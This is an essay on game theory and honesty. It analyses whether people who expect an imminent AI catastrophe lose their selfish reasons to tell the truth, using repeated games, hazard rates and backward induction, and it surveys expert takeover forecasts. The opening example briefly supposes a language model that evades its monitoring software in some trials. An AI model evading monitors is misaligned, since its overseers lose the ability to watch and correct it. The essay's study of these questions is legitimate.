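# Endgame reasoning: how expecting imminent catastrophe affects honesty and cooperation

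## The last-period argument and the people it might apply to

Endgame reasoning means deciding how to treat other people based on the belief that dealings with them will soon end. People who cooperate while they expect to meet again have less reason to do so at their final meeting, because a partner will have no later chance to punish a betrayal. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call the resulting drop in cooperation the last-period effect. The same reasoning now applies on a larger scale, because some of the people who work on artificial intelligence believe that it may end human life, or human control over events, within a few years. If they are right, one ordinary reason for telling the truth and keeping promises, the need for other people's trust later on, may be weakening.

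A hypothetical researcher expects an AI catastrophe within three years. Senior people in the field hold similar views. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, called an AI takeover a high risk within three years, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The researcher has found that a language model sometimes evades the software that monitors it, in 4 trials out of 50 and under conditions unlike normal use. Next month a legislature will vote on a bill that requires safety tests before release. An accurate account of the experiment may not persuade anyone. If the researcher tells the committee that the model "routinely" escapes monitoring, the bill may pass. Other scientists would need a year or two to repeat the work and expose the exaggeration. In an ordinary career, the researcher would then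 lose grants, invitations and the next committee's attention. With three years left, the researcher wonders how many of those losses would come before the catastrophe.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the researcher's reasoning looks like this:

1. A lie or a broken promise can bring a gain now.
2. People who learn of it will trust the liar less, and over the following years their distrust will cost the liar more than the lie gained. (Assumption)
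3. That later cost is the reason to be honest. (Assumption)
4. A catastrophe will come soon, whatever the person now deciding does. (Assumption)
5. After the catastrophe nobody will reward past honesty or punish past deceit. (Assumption)
6. Nobody will discover the lie and react to it in the time that remains. (Assumption)
7. So the later cost of lying will never fall due. (Follows from 4, 5 and 6)
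8. So deception is cheap now. (Follows from 3 and 7)

The inferences are sound, but several of the assumptions fit the researcher's own case badly. The detection lag, the time it takes others to learn of a betrayal and react, is one or two years in the example, so the exposure would come before the expected catastrophe, when the researcher most needs a hearing. The researcher also hopes that the bill will help prevent the catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with treating its date as fixed. Finally, many people tell the truth out of principle or habit as well as prudence, and the argument removes only the prudential reason.

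"Cheap" in the conclusion means that the lie does little harm to the liar. It still harms the legislators who rely on the false figure and other researchers whose accurate findings then meet more suspicion.

### The game behind the argument

Game theorists usually study the conflict between a gain now and trust later through the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form one hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

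Suppose the researcher and an official each choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting benefits a player at the expense of a partner who cooperates. The researcher cooperates by reporting the result accurately and defects by inflating it. The official cooperates by giving the evidence a fair hearing and keeping the promises made to obtain it, such as confidentiality for unpublished data, and defects by exploiting the researcher's candour. In each cell below, the researcher's payoff comes first.

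| | Official cooperates | Official defects |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Researcher defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the 5 for betraying a cooperator the temptation, the 3 for mutual cooperation the reward, the 1 for mutual defection the punishment, and the 0 for being the only cooperator the sucker's payoff. Any four payoffs ranked in that order, from highest to lowest, produce the dilemma. For repeated play, the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* also requires that twice the reward exceed the sum of the temptation and the sucker's payoff. Here 6 exceeds 5, so two players who took turns betraying each other would each average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating throughout.

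In a one-shot game, played only once, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. By defecting, the researcher gets 5 instead of 3 if the official cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the official defects. The same scores apply to the official. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

In a repeated game, players face the same situation many times and can react to what happened before. Betrayal still brings the researcher 2 extra points in the round where it happens. But if the official responds by defecting from then on, the researcher gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round. The first of those rounds cancels the gain, and each one after it adds a loss of 2 points. The threat works only if later rounds are likely enough, and how likely they must be depends on the payoffs. A further difficulty arises if both players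 know which round will be the last, because they can reason backwards from it.

Reputation extends the threat beyond the original pair. A person's reputation is what others expect of them based on past conduct, and so how far others will trust them. An official who never meets the researcher again can warn the next committee, which then defects in the official's place. This works only if news travels and the next committee can tell an exaggeration from an honest mistake. The game also simplifies the case, because a legislator who hears inflated testimony often cannot betray the witness in return and can only decide whether to believe the next one. The table still shows the trade-off that matters for the argument, between a gain now and a loss of trust later.

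### Three meanings of "the end"

Whether anyone could still reward honesty after a catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe, and people who warn about AI use the same words for different events. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, noted that "doom" means literal extinction to some of them, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, listed six moments that "timelines" (beliefs about when AI will become able to transform or end human life) can refer to. They include the creation of an AI system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of every person. Years could separate the first from the last, and for most of that time people would still deal with one another and remember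 who had lied.

Extinction is the one case in which it is plainly true that nobody will reward honesty or punish deceit afterwards. No one will be left to give grants, keep up friendships or take revenge, but no one will be left to enjoy what a lie gained either. Only benefits that arrive before extinction count, so if it comes within ten years, a deception that would take longer than that to bring any benefit is as worthless as a reputation that would.

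In a second kind of ending, people survive, but society changes so much that their old reputations no longer matter. If AI systems do all research, nobody will choose a human researcher by track record. A good reputation would no longer bring professional benefits such as jobs, funding and access to officials. People would still keep their welfare, family and friends, and perhaps their legal liability. Professional records might also survive, and machines that outperform any human investigator could read all of them, which would make an old lie easier to find.

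If one party wins a lasting victory, there will still be future rewards and punishments, but the winner will control them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which presents a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a version of this in which developers succeed in making superhuman AI do what they want, and power by default passes to a few dozen technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch. Only the winners can then punish anyone, and they can do so as they please. Someone who expects this has less reason to keep faith with the likely losers and more reason to keep faith with the likely winners. Someone who cannot tell which side will win has reason to be careful with both.

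Concern about who comes out ahead already affects policy. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration sees slowing down as itself a threat because China would not pause. Power could also shift in milder ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

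A takeover by AI systems can fall under any of these headings. It may kill everyone, or it may leave people alive under AI control. Neighbours and colleagues could then still reward and punish one another in small matters, but no person's reputation would give them influence over large ones.

### The people and their forecasts

The argument matters most for AI safety actors, meaning the researchers, companies, funders, campaigners and officials who say they act to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. One person can hold several of these roles. Christiano, whom Patel (2026) interviewed in *Paul Christiano*, heads the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, and earlier led work on AI safety at OpenAI and then at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Many others work for the companies that build the technology. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's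 chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

These people do not all belong to one camp. On resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with people's lives. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects replies from researchers who agreed about the danger, several of whom still worked at the companies Coxon criticized. One, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, offered to give up an entire equity stake "in a heartbeat" for a one percent better chance of survival. The last-period argument is about the prospect of personal loss. If Thomas means it, that prospect may matter less to such people than the argument implies. They could then be harder to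 tempt with private gain and harder to deter with damage to their careers.

Their estimates vary widely. Christiano told Patel that the chance of an AI takeover within the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers pressed ahead without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year estimate as near 50 percent if the companies fail to act. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" from smarter-than-human AI, without giving a date (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). In Scribner's collection, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives the highest estimate,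 99.99 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, at the low end, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

Broader groups of experts give lower figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, while the audience gave a median of about 50 percent before the discussion began. The questions differed somewhat, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an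 event, and people who work in AI safety are self-selected in a similar way. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert answered 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and concluded that most do not share the existential worry. The last-period argument therefore does not apply to AI researchers in general.

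Expected dates also differ widely, though many moved closer during 2026. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, tracks the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best humans in the world without it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote on November 10 that they all now thought this was likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Mowshowitz thought the 2027 date somewhat less likely than not. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil estimated the chance of an explosive improvement before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any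 human expert. Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent and Erdil at about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The last large survey of the wider field, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), gave a 2023 median of 2047 for human-level machine intelligence, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 answer.

Such dates are an unreliable basis for an irreversible act. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) placed full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* predicts that the dates will slip again, and that in 2028 people will still be expecting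 the event soon. The revisions in 2026 have all moved the dates earlier, but someone who lies on the strength of a forecast is at risk if it is wrong in either direction. Mowshowitz, who takes the short dates seriously, warns against plans that assume the crucial events happen in 2027 and fail if they take longer. That warning applies to a deception that is safe only if the world changes on schedule.

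The chance that the researcher's reputation will still matter in a year depends on which event would make it irrelevant. Besides the 10 percent chance of a takeover within a year, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, would arrive in that time if development does not slow. If only a takeover would make the reputation irrelevant, the chance that it still matters is about 90 percent. If the arrival of superintelligence would be enough, the chance is about two in three.

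## How the chance of survival sets the value of a reputation

A 90 percent chance that a reputation will still matter in a year may or may not keep its owner honest. That depends on how much the owner would gain now from a betrayal, how much trust is worth in each later dealing, and how many later dealings are likely. Game theorists combine these quantities in an inequality that gives the lowest chance of meeting again at which a self-interested player does better by cooperating.

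### The threshold for cooperation

Suppose the researcher and the official from the earlier example play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The chance that they will play at least one more round is the same after every round. This chance is the continuation probability, which game theorists usually write as δ (delta). The official follows a strategy called the grim trigger, which means cooperating until the researcher defects and then defecting in every later round.

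Let T, R and P stand for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs in the earlier table (5, 3 and 1). After a betrayal the researcher may as well go on defecting, because cooperating with someone who always defects brings 0 instead of 1. The researcher's choice now looks like this:

| | This round | Next round | The round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the researcher keeps cooperating | 3 | 3 | 3 |
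| Payoff if the researcher betrays now | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the round takes place | 1 | δ | δ² |

To find what each course is worth, multiply every payoff by the chance that its round takes place, and add up the results. The sum 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ), so steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). Betrayal is worth T now, plus P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

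R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value the players can expect one more round on average, and the loss of 2 points in that round cancels the gain. Waiting does not change the comparison for the researcher, because the chances and payoffs are the same at the start of every round.

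In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) derive the same condition and note that the grim trigger is the strongest punishment available. So 0.5 is the lowest possible threshold for honesty, and any forgiveness raises it. If the official went back to cooperating after two rounds of defection, δ would have to be at least 0.62. If the official forgave after one round, the researcher would lose at most 2 points, and only if that round took place, so any chance of an earlier end would make betrayal the better choice.

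### Why a possible end works like impatience

Textbooks often derive the same threshold for a game that never ends, played by people who care less about later payoffs than earlier ones. A player who values next year's income at 80 percent of this year's multiplies it by 0.8, and the following year's income by 0.8 twice. A perfectly patient player with an 80 percent chance of reaching each following year makes the same calculation. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, call the two situations theoretically equivalent, but found that people respond to them slightly differently.

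If someone is both impatient and at risk, the two factors multiply. A person who values next year at 95 percent of this year and has an 80 percent chance of reaching it should weight next year at 0.76 of this year. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief Zero Determinant strategies in iterated 2x2 games* (Roemheld, 2013) combines both factors into a single number in this way. The calculations below leave out ordinary impatience, so δ measures only the chance that the dealings continue. This makes honesty look slightly more attractive than it would to an impatient person.

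The equivalence holds even if life after the end is worth something. Suppose the researcher would receive 100 points when the dealings stop, whether honest or not. The same expected amount then appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. An AI transition that left everyone rich but made old reputations irrelevant would therefore weaken the incentive to be honest as much as an equally likely extinction would. The calculation assumes that the players cannot affect when the end comes.

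### From a yearly hazard to a continuation probability

Forecasts of catastrophe usually cover a span of years, while people deal with one another every week, every month or once a decade. The hazard rate, which is the chance that catastrophe comes in a given year if it has not come before, connects these timescales. With a steady hazard of 20 percent a year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.8, and the chance of surviving three is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Christiano's estimate of a nearly 50 percent chance of AI takeover within three years, if the companies fail to act, therefore corresponds to a steady hazard of about 20 percent a year.

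Most experts' forecasts imply a far lower risk. The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. Spread evenly over the remaining years, that is about 0.14 percent a year, too small to noticeably change anyone's reasons for honesty. The real risk would probably vary over time, and a known end date raises other problems, but a constant rate is enough to show how much it matters how often people deal with each other.

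When dealings happen more than once a year, the yearly survival chance has to cover several rounds. With monthly dealings, the chance of surviving all twelve rounds must be 0.8, so the continuation probability for each month is the twelfth root of 0.8, or about 0.98. The table shows the same conversion for other intervals, always at a 20 percent yearly hazard. Its last column gives the value of a good reputation, which is the expected number of later dealings multiplied by the 2 points that trust adds to each.

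| How often the partners deal | Continuation probability | Later dealings to expect | Value of a good reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.996 | 233 | 465 points |
| Every month | 0.98 | 53 | 107 points |
| Every year | 0.80 | 4 | 8 points |
| Every four years | 0.41 | 0.7 | 1.4 points |

An ordinary betrayal gains 2 points, so at this hazard it is worthwhile only between the partners who meet every four years, because the break-even interval is about 3.1 years. Partners who meet monthly have more than fifty times as much to lose as to gain, and the yearly hazard would have to exceed 99.9 percent before betrayal was worthwhile.

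The hazard matters most to people who would otherwise have had a long future together. For partners who deal once a year, a good reputation is worth 198 points at a hazard of 1 percent, 38 points at 5 percent, 8 points at 20 percent and 2 points at 50 percent. Most of the value is gone long before the hazard reaches the threshold of 0.5. This loss would make no difference to a person who faces only small temptations, but a larger temptation that made no sense at a hazard of 5 percent can become attractive at 20 percent.

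### Large temptations

Suppose that a betrayal would bring the researcher 21 points instead of 5, with the other payoffs unchanged. The threshold becomes (21 − 3)/(21 − 1), or 0.9. Between partners who deal once a year, cooperation fails when the hazard passes 10 percent. At 20 percent, the researcher would gain 18 points by betraying and lose a reputation worth 8. Cooperation still holds between partners who deal monthly, because their continuation probability of 0.98 is well above 0.9.

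A payoff of 21 breaks the rule that taking turns at betrayal must not score higher than steady cooperation, since players who took turns would average 10.5 points a round instead of 3. It makes more sense to treat 21 as the payoff from an exceptional opportunity that only one side has, such as a single vote that would decide the fate of the researcher's life's work. The threshold is still 0.9 if the opportunity comes once and every later dealing is ordinary, because the betrayer collects T only in the first round whether or not the opportunity recurs.

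How tempting a gain is depends on what else the two people do together. An 18-point gain outweighs the value of a relationship limited to an annual hearing, but not that of a working relationship with monthly meetings, which is worth 107 points at the same hazard. A witness who sees a committee once a year has much more at stake than that relationship if the witness's closest collaborators would also hear of a lie and react to it.

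### Betrayals that take time to discover

Victims often discover a betrayal only after a delay, though the discussion so far has assumed that they learn of it at once. A deceiver who expects the world to end may hope that it ends before the betrayal is discovered. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) analyse repeated games in which players see only noisy evidence of each other's conduct and stop cooperating once a statistical test finds enough evidence of cheating. They give financial auditing and anti-doping rules in sport as examples. Under the Athlete Biological Passport, officials track an athlete's blood and other markers over time and impose sanctions only when the accumulated record makes it sufficiently unlikely that the athlete is clean.

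Consider a deception that lasts, such as a falsified safety record that brings in T every round until someone exposes it. If that takes L rounds, the deceiver gains an extra T − R in each of those rounds and loses R − P in every round afterwards. Setting the expected gains against the expected losses, in the same way as before, gives

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

where δ^L is δ multiplied by itself L times, the chance that the dealings survive the entire lag. The right-hand side has not changed. The condition that Capitaine and colleagues prove has the same form, with a small allowance for mistaken punishments.

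At a yearly hazard of 20 percent, deception is the better choice if it stays hidden for four years, because the chance of surviving that long is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41, which is below 0.5. If the deception is discovered after three years, honesty is slightly better, because the chance of surviving until then is 0.51. The next table gives the longest delay before discovery at which honesty is still the better choice, for partners who deal with each other often.

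| Yearly hazard | If the deception brings 5 points a round | If it brings 21 points a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 years | 10 years |
| 5 percent | 13.5 years | 2 years |
| 10 percent | 6.6 years | 1 year |
| 20 percent | 3.1 years | 6 months |
| 50 percent | 1 year | 2 months |

Frequent meetings do not help here as they did before, because they multiply the deceiver's gains during the lag as well as the losses after it. Whether deception benefits the deceiver therefore depends on how many years the lag lasts.

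A single lie is harder to justify than a continuing one, because the liar gains only once but loses trust permanently when the lie is discovered. If two parties deal once a year, ordinarily gain 2 points each time, and face a 20 percent chance of catastrophe each year, a liar whose one-off lie is discovered after four years can expect to lose about 4 points as a result. The lie would have to stay hidden for eight years before the liar could expect to gain overall.

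The researcher's exaggeration to the committee is a lie of this kind, and would take a year or two to detect. If the researcher testifies every year and the lie gains 2 points, the expected loss from exposure after two years is 6.4 points at a 20 percent hazard, so even someone who cares only about reputation would do better not to lie. If the lie gained 18 points instead of 2, it would tempt the researcher at any hazard above about 9 percent. Near-certainty about the date could also reverse the result. Being 90 percent sure of a catastrophe within three years implies a yearly hazard of about 54 percent, and at that rate even the 2-point lie gains more than it loses in expectation.

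Withdrawing trust sooner can help deter deception, but doing so on thin evidence will sometimes punish honest people, and a person who may lose trust anyway has less reason to earn it. In the condition that Capitaine and colleagues use, a 5 percent chance of wrongful punishment raises the threshold in the ordinary game from 0.5 to about 0.54. At a 20 percent hazard, this shortens the longest tolerable lag from 3.1 years to 2.8. Better evidence avoids this trade-off because it reveals deception sooner without causing more honest people to be accused.

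Short horizons endanger some kinds of honesty long before others. Colleagues who exchange results every month and would soon notice a false one have strong selfish reasons to be truthful, even if they expect the world to end within a few years. The danger lies in betrayals that are rare, large and hard to detect. A company that secretly trained a model beyond a limit it had promised to respect might gain a great deal, face the choice only once or twice, and hide what it had done for years. At a hazard of 20 percent, rivals and regulators who rely on the company's fear for its reputation would need to discover the breach within months. Even if the company's staff were honest in every routine report, that would be little evidence of how the company would act in such a case.

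### How catastrophe compares with ordinary endings

People already work with partners who may be gone next year. EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026) reports that the median American employee had then been with their employer for 4.1 years, and that 20.6 percent had been there for a year or less. If all jobs were equally likely to end in any year, the median would imply a yearly chance of ending of about 16 percent, and the share of recent arrivals would imply about 21 percent. But the risk varies a good deal with age. Median tenure was 3.0 years among workers aged 25 to 34 and 9.6 years among those aged 55 to 64.

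Firms disappear at a similar rate. Of the private businesses in Florida established by March 2021, 45.2 percent were still active five years later, a loss of about 15 percent a year, according to WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026). Fréchette and Yuksel suggest that markets that firms often leave resemble games that end at random, while settings with long-lived players, such as political parties, are closer to the endless game with discounting.

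A 20 percent yearly chance that a relationship will end is therefore not unusual, and workplaces and supply chains function despite it. The prospect of future dealings between the two partners would not be enough to sustain all of them. A supplier that has a 15 percent chance of failing each year, and receives one large order a year from a given customer, has a continuation probability of 0.85. That is above the ordinary threshold of 0.5 but below the 0.9 that applies when cheating would bring 21 points. Businesses in that position rely on contracts and courts, and on the prospect that other customers will hear about any cheating.

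An employee's reputation follows them to a new company because the new employer can ask the old one. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of theoretical models, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that the scope for cooperation in a large population depends on how people interact, what information they have, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Where news travels well, a dishonest person escapes few of the consequences by changing jobs, whereas extinction, or a change that makes human track records irrelevant, ends every relationship at once.

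For that reason, the same catastrophe hazard damages a professional reputation more than a tie with one employer. Suppose a person deals with an employer once a year on a matter that requires trust, and the job has a 16 percent chance of ending each year. The employer's good opinion is worth 10.5 points. Adding an independent 20 percent hazard of catastrophe lowers it to 4.1 points, a fall of about 60 percent. If the person's standing in the whole profession has only a 3 percent chance of lapsing each year, through retirement or a change of career, it is worth 65 points. The same catastrophe hazard lowers it to 7 points, a fall of almost 90 percent.

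In absolute terms, the professional reputation is still worth more than a single employer's opinion, but it has lost much of its extra power to deter misconduct. A scientist who would never have risked a career for a gain of 18 points might now do so, while still treating the people in the office much as before.

### The folk theorem and its limit

The threshold for the prisoner's dilemma is a special case of a much broader result, called the folk theorem because game theorists commonly knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Under the folk theorem, if a game is repeated without a fixed end and the players give enough weight to the future, any average payoffs the game can produce can be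 sustained in a Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the punishment would leave them with.

The proof uses the same threat as before. If anyone departs from the pattern of behaviour the players have settled on, the others switch permanently to punishment. Capitaine and colleagues recount that James Friedman proved a version of the theorem in 1971, and that later work extended it to players who discount the future and to players who see only imperfect signals of what others have done.

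The theorem explains how selfish people could cooperate without a court or a conscience, but as Roemheld points out, it establishes only which outcomes players can reach, not which they will reach. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the future is, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Lopsided arrangements can be stable too. For example, the researcher and the official could both cooperate in odd rounds, while the researcher exploits the official in even ones. The official would average 1.5 points, which is still better than the 1 point that refusing the arrangement would bring. The economist Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

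A long enough future is therefore necessary for this kind of cooperation but not sufficient. Each player also needs some confidence in the other, because someone who cooperates with a committed defector gets 0 in the first round instead of 1. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a stricter test that accounts for this risk. Suppose the researcher thinks the official is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to defect in every round. Cooperating is then the better choice only if δ is at least 0.6, rather than 0.5. In their survey, they report that experimental subjects cooperate more when a game passes this test, although many still defect.

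By the same reasoning, the researcher needs more trust in the official as the hazard rises. With yearly dealings and a hazard of 5 percent, the researcher should cooperate if there is at least a 3 percent chance that the official is willing to cooperate. The required chance rises to 14 percent at a hazard of 20 percent, to 27 percent at 30 percent and to 50 percent at 40 percent. At a hazard of 50 percent, the researcher would have to be certain. Expecting an early end can thus undermine cooperation even when both people still have a selfish reason to continue, if each begins to doubt that the other sees it that way.

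Reputation also does less to sustain cooperation in large groups. According to *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014), when many players observe one another only through noisy signals, we should not expect the kind of cooperation the folk theorem describes. Their behaviour in every round should instead stay close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, because one person's betrayal hardly changes what the others observe and so gives them little to react to. A few dozen specialists who check one another's papers can hold each other to account through the threat of lost trust, but thousands of people who know each other mainly through headlines and rumour have much less chance of doing so, even if they expect to be around for decades.

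## Known end dates, uncertain end dates and differing beliefs

The researcher and the official have so far faced the same chance of meeting again after every round, so neither could know which round would be the last. Some dealings have a known end date, such as the day an official leaves office. Game theorists analyse these by backward induction: they work out the best choice in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

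### Ten rounds with a known end

Suppose the two play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, with the same payoffs as before.

1. In round 10, nobody will have a later chance to react to a betrayal, so both defect, as they would in a one-shot game.
2. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating in round 9 therefore earns them nothing later, and both defect again.
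3. In round 8, both know that they will defect in rounds 9 and 10, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 8 either.
4. The same reasoning carries back through the earlier rounds to round 1.

Each player ends up with 10 points, when steady cooperation would have earned them 30. A longer game does not change this, because cooperation unravels over a thousand rounds just as it does over ten. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, call this result disturbing, since people who play such games in experiments often cooperate for a while and earn more than the theory predicts.

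The argument assumes that both players know which round is the last, that both care only about their own points, and that both of these facts are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each player knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without limit. Each step back from the last round requires another layer of this knowledge. In round 10, the researcher needs to know only the payoffs. In round 9, the researcher must also be sure that the official is selfish and will defect in round 10. In round 8, the researcher must be sure that the official is sure of the same thing about the researcher. A ten-round game needs nine such layers, and few real partners know each other that well.

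### An end that may come in any round

If every round instead has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, the players again expect ten rounds on average, but they never know that a round is the last. Even in round 50 they expect nine more. The continuation probability of 0.9 is well above the threshold of 0.5, so the threat of lost trust can sustain cooperation throughout.

Forecasts about AI mostly describe an uncertain end, giving probabilities rather than a fixed date, so someone who accepts them has no known last round from which to reason backwards.

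Cooperation can unravel even when the end is uncertain, if the risk of ending keeps growing. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes a game without a fixed end in which the chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls towards 0.5. Mutual cooperation brings each player 2 points, mutual defection brings 0, and a betrayed cooperator loses 3. If betrayal brings 5 points, cooperation requires at least a 0.6 chance of another round. The chance eventually falls below 0.6 and stays there, so from some round onwards the players cannot sustain cooperation, and the earlier rounds unravel as they would before a fixed end. If betrayal brings only 4 points, the required chance is 0.5, and cooperation can last because the chance of another round always stays above that.

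Some cooperation can survive even if the chance of continuing falls towards zero, provided it does not fall too fast. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, worked out the condition for this in an important class of games where players can choose how much to cooperate. Partners in these games can entrust each other with a little less every year, which the all-or-nothing prisoner's dilemma does not allow.

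A brief danger has a very different effect from a lasting one. If two partners who deal once a year have only a 40 percent chance of surviving the coming year, but a 95 percent chance in every year after that, a partner who betrays the other now gains 2 points but loses 16 in expectation. Both have good selfish reasons to stay honest through the dangerous year, as long as their reputations will still matter afterwards.

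### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 how strange the conclusions of backward induction can be. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one potential rival must decide whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and everyone sees what has happened before. If a rival enters, the store can share the market peacefully or start a price war that hurts both. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives Selten's payoffs for each town:

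| What happens in the town | Rival's payoff | Chain store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The rival enters and the store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

Common sense suggests that the store should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, works through a case in which the store fights seven rivals and the next nine then stay away. Those nine markets alone bring the store 45 points, more than the 40 it would get by sharing all 20.

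Backward induction rules this strategy out. In the twentieth town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival enters. The nineteenth rival knows that a price war could not change what happens in the twentieth town, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, and the store ends up sharing the market in all 20.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that in this argument, even if the store had fought each of the first 19 rivals, the twentieth would still confidently expect a peaceful response. They trace the paradox to common knowledge, which makes everyone so certain of the store's motives that nothing it does can change their expectations. If an official were equally certain that the researcher was selfish, twenty years of accurate testimony would give no reason to believe the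 researcher's last report.

### How a little doubt restores reputation

Rosenthal replaced certainty about other players' choices with estimates of how likely each choice was. People make mistakes, cannot always be bothered to analyse a game fully, and may disagree about what is rational. In one of Rosenthal's examples, two players take turns either to stop the game or to pass. A player who passes loses a point if the other stops at the next turn, but both gain if they keep passing for long enough. Rosenthal assumed that players choose the better option more reliably when more is at stake.

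At the last turn, the player stops with a probability of 90 percent. The chance of a pass there gives the player one turn earlier more reason to pass, so the probability of stopping at that turn is 78 percent. One turn before that, it is about 64 percent. The probability keeps falling at each earlier turn and reaches zero well before the reasoning gets back to the first turn, so both players are certain to pass in the early turns.

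*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a different kind of doubt to the chain store game. Rivals suspect that the store's owner may enjoy price wars and would fight even in the last town. This gives an owner who does not enjoy them a reason to fight early rivals, because responding peacefully even once would reveal that dislike and encourage every later rival to enter.

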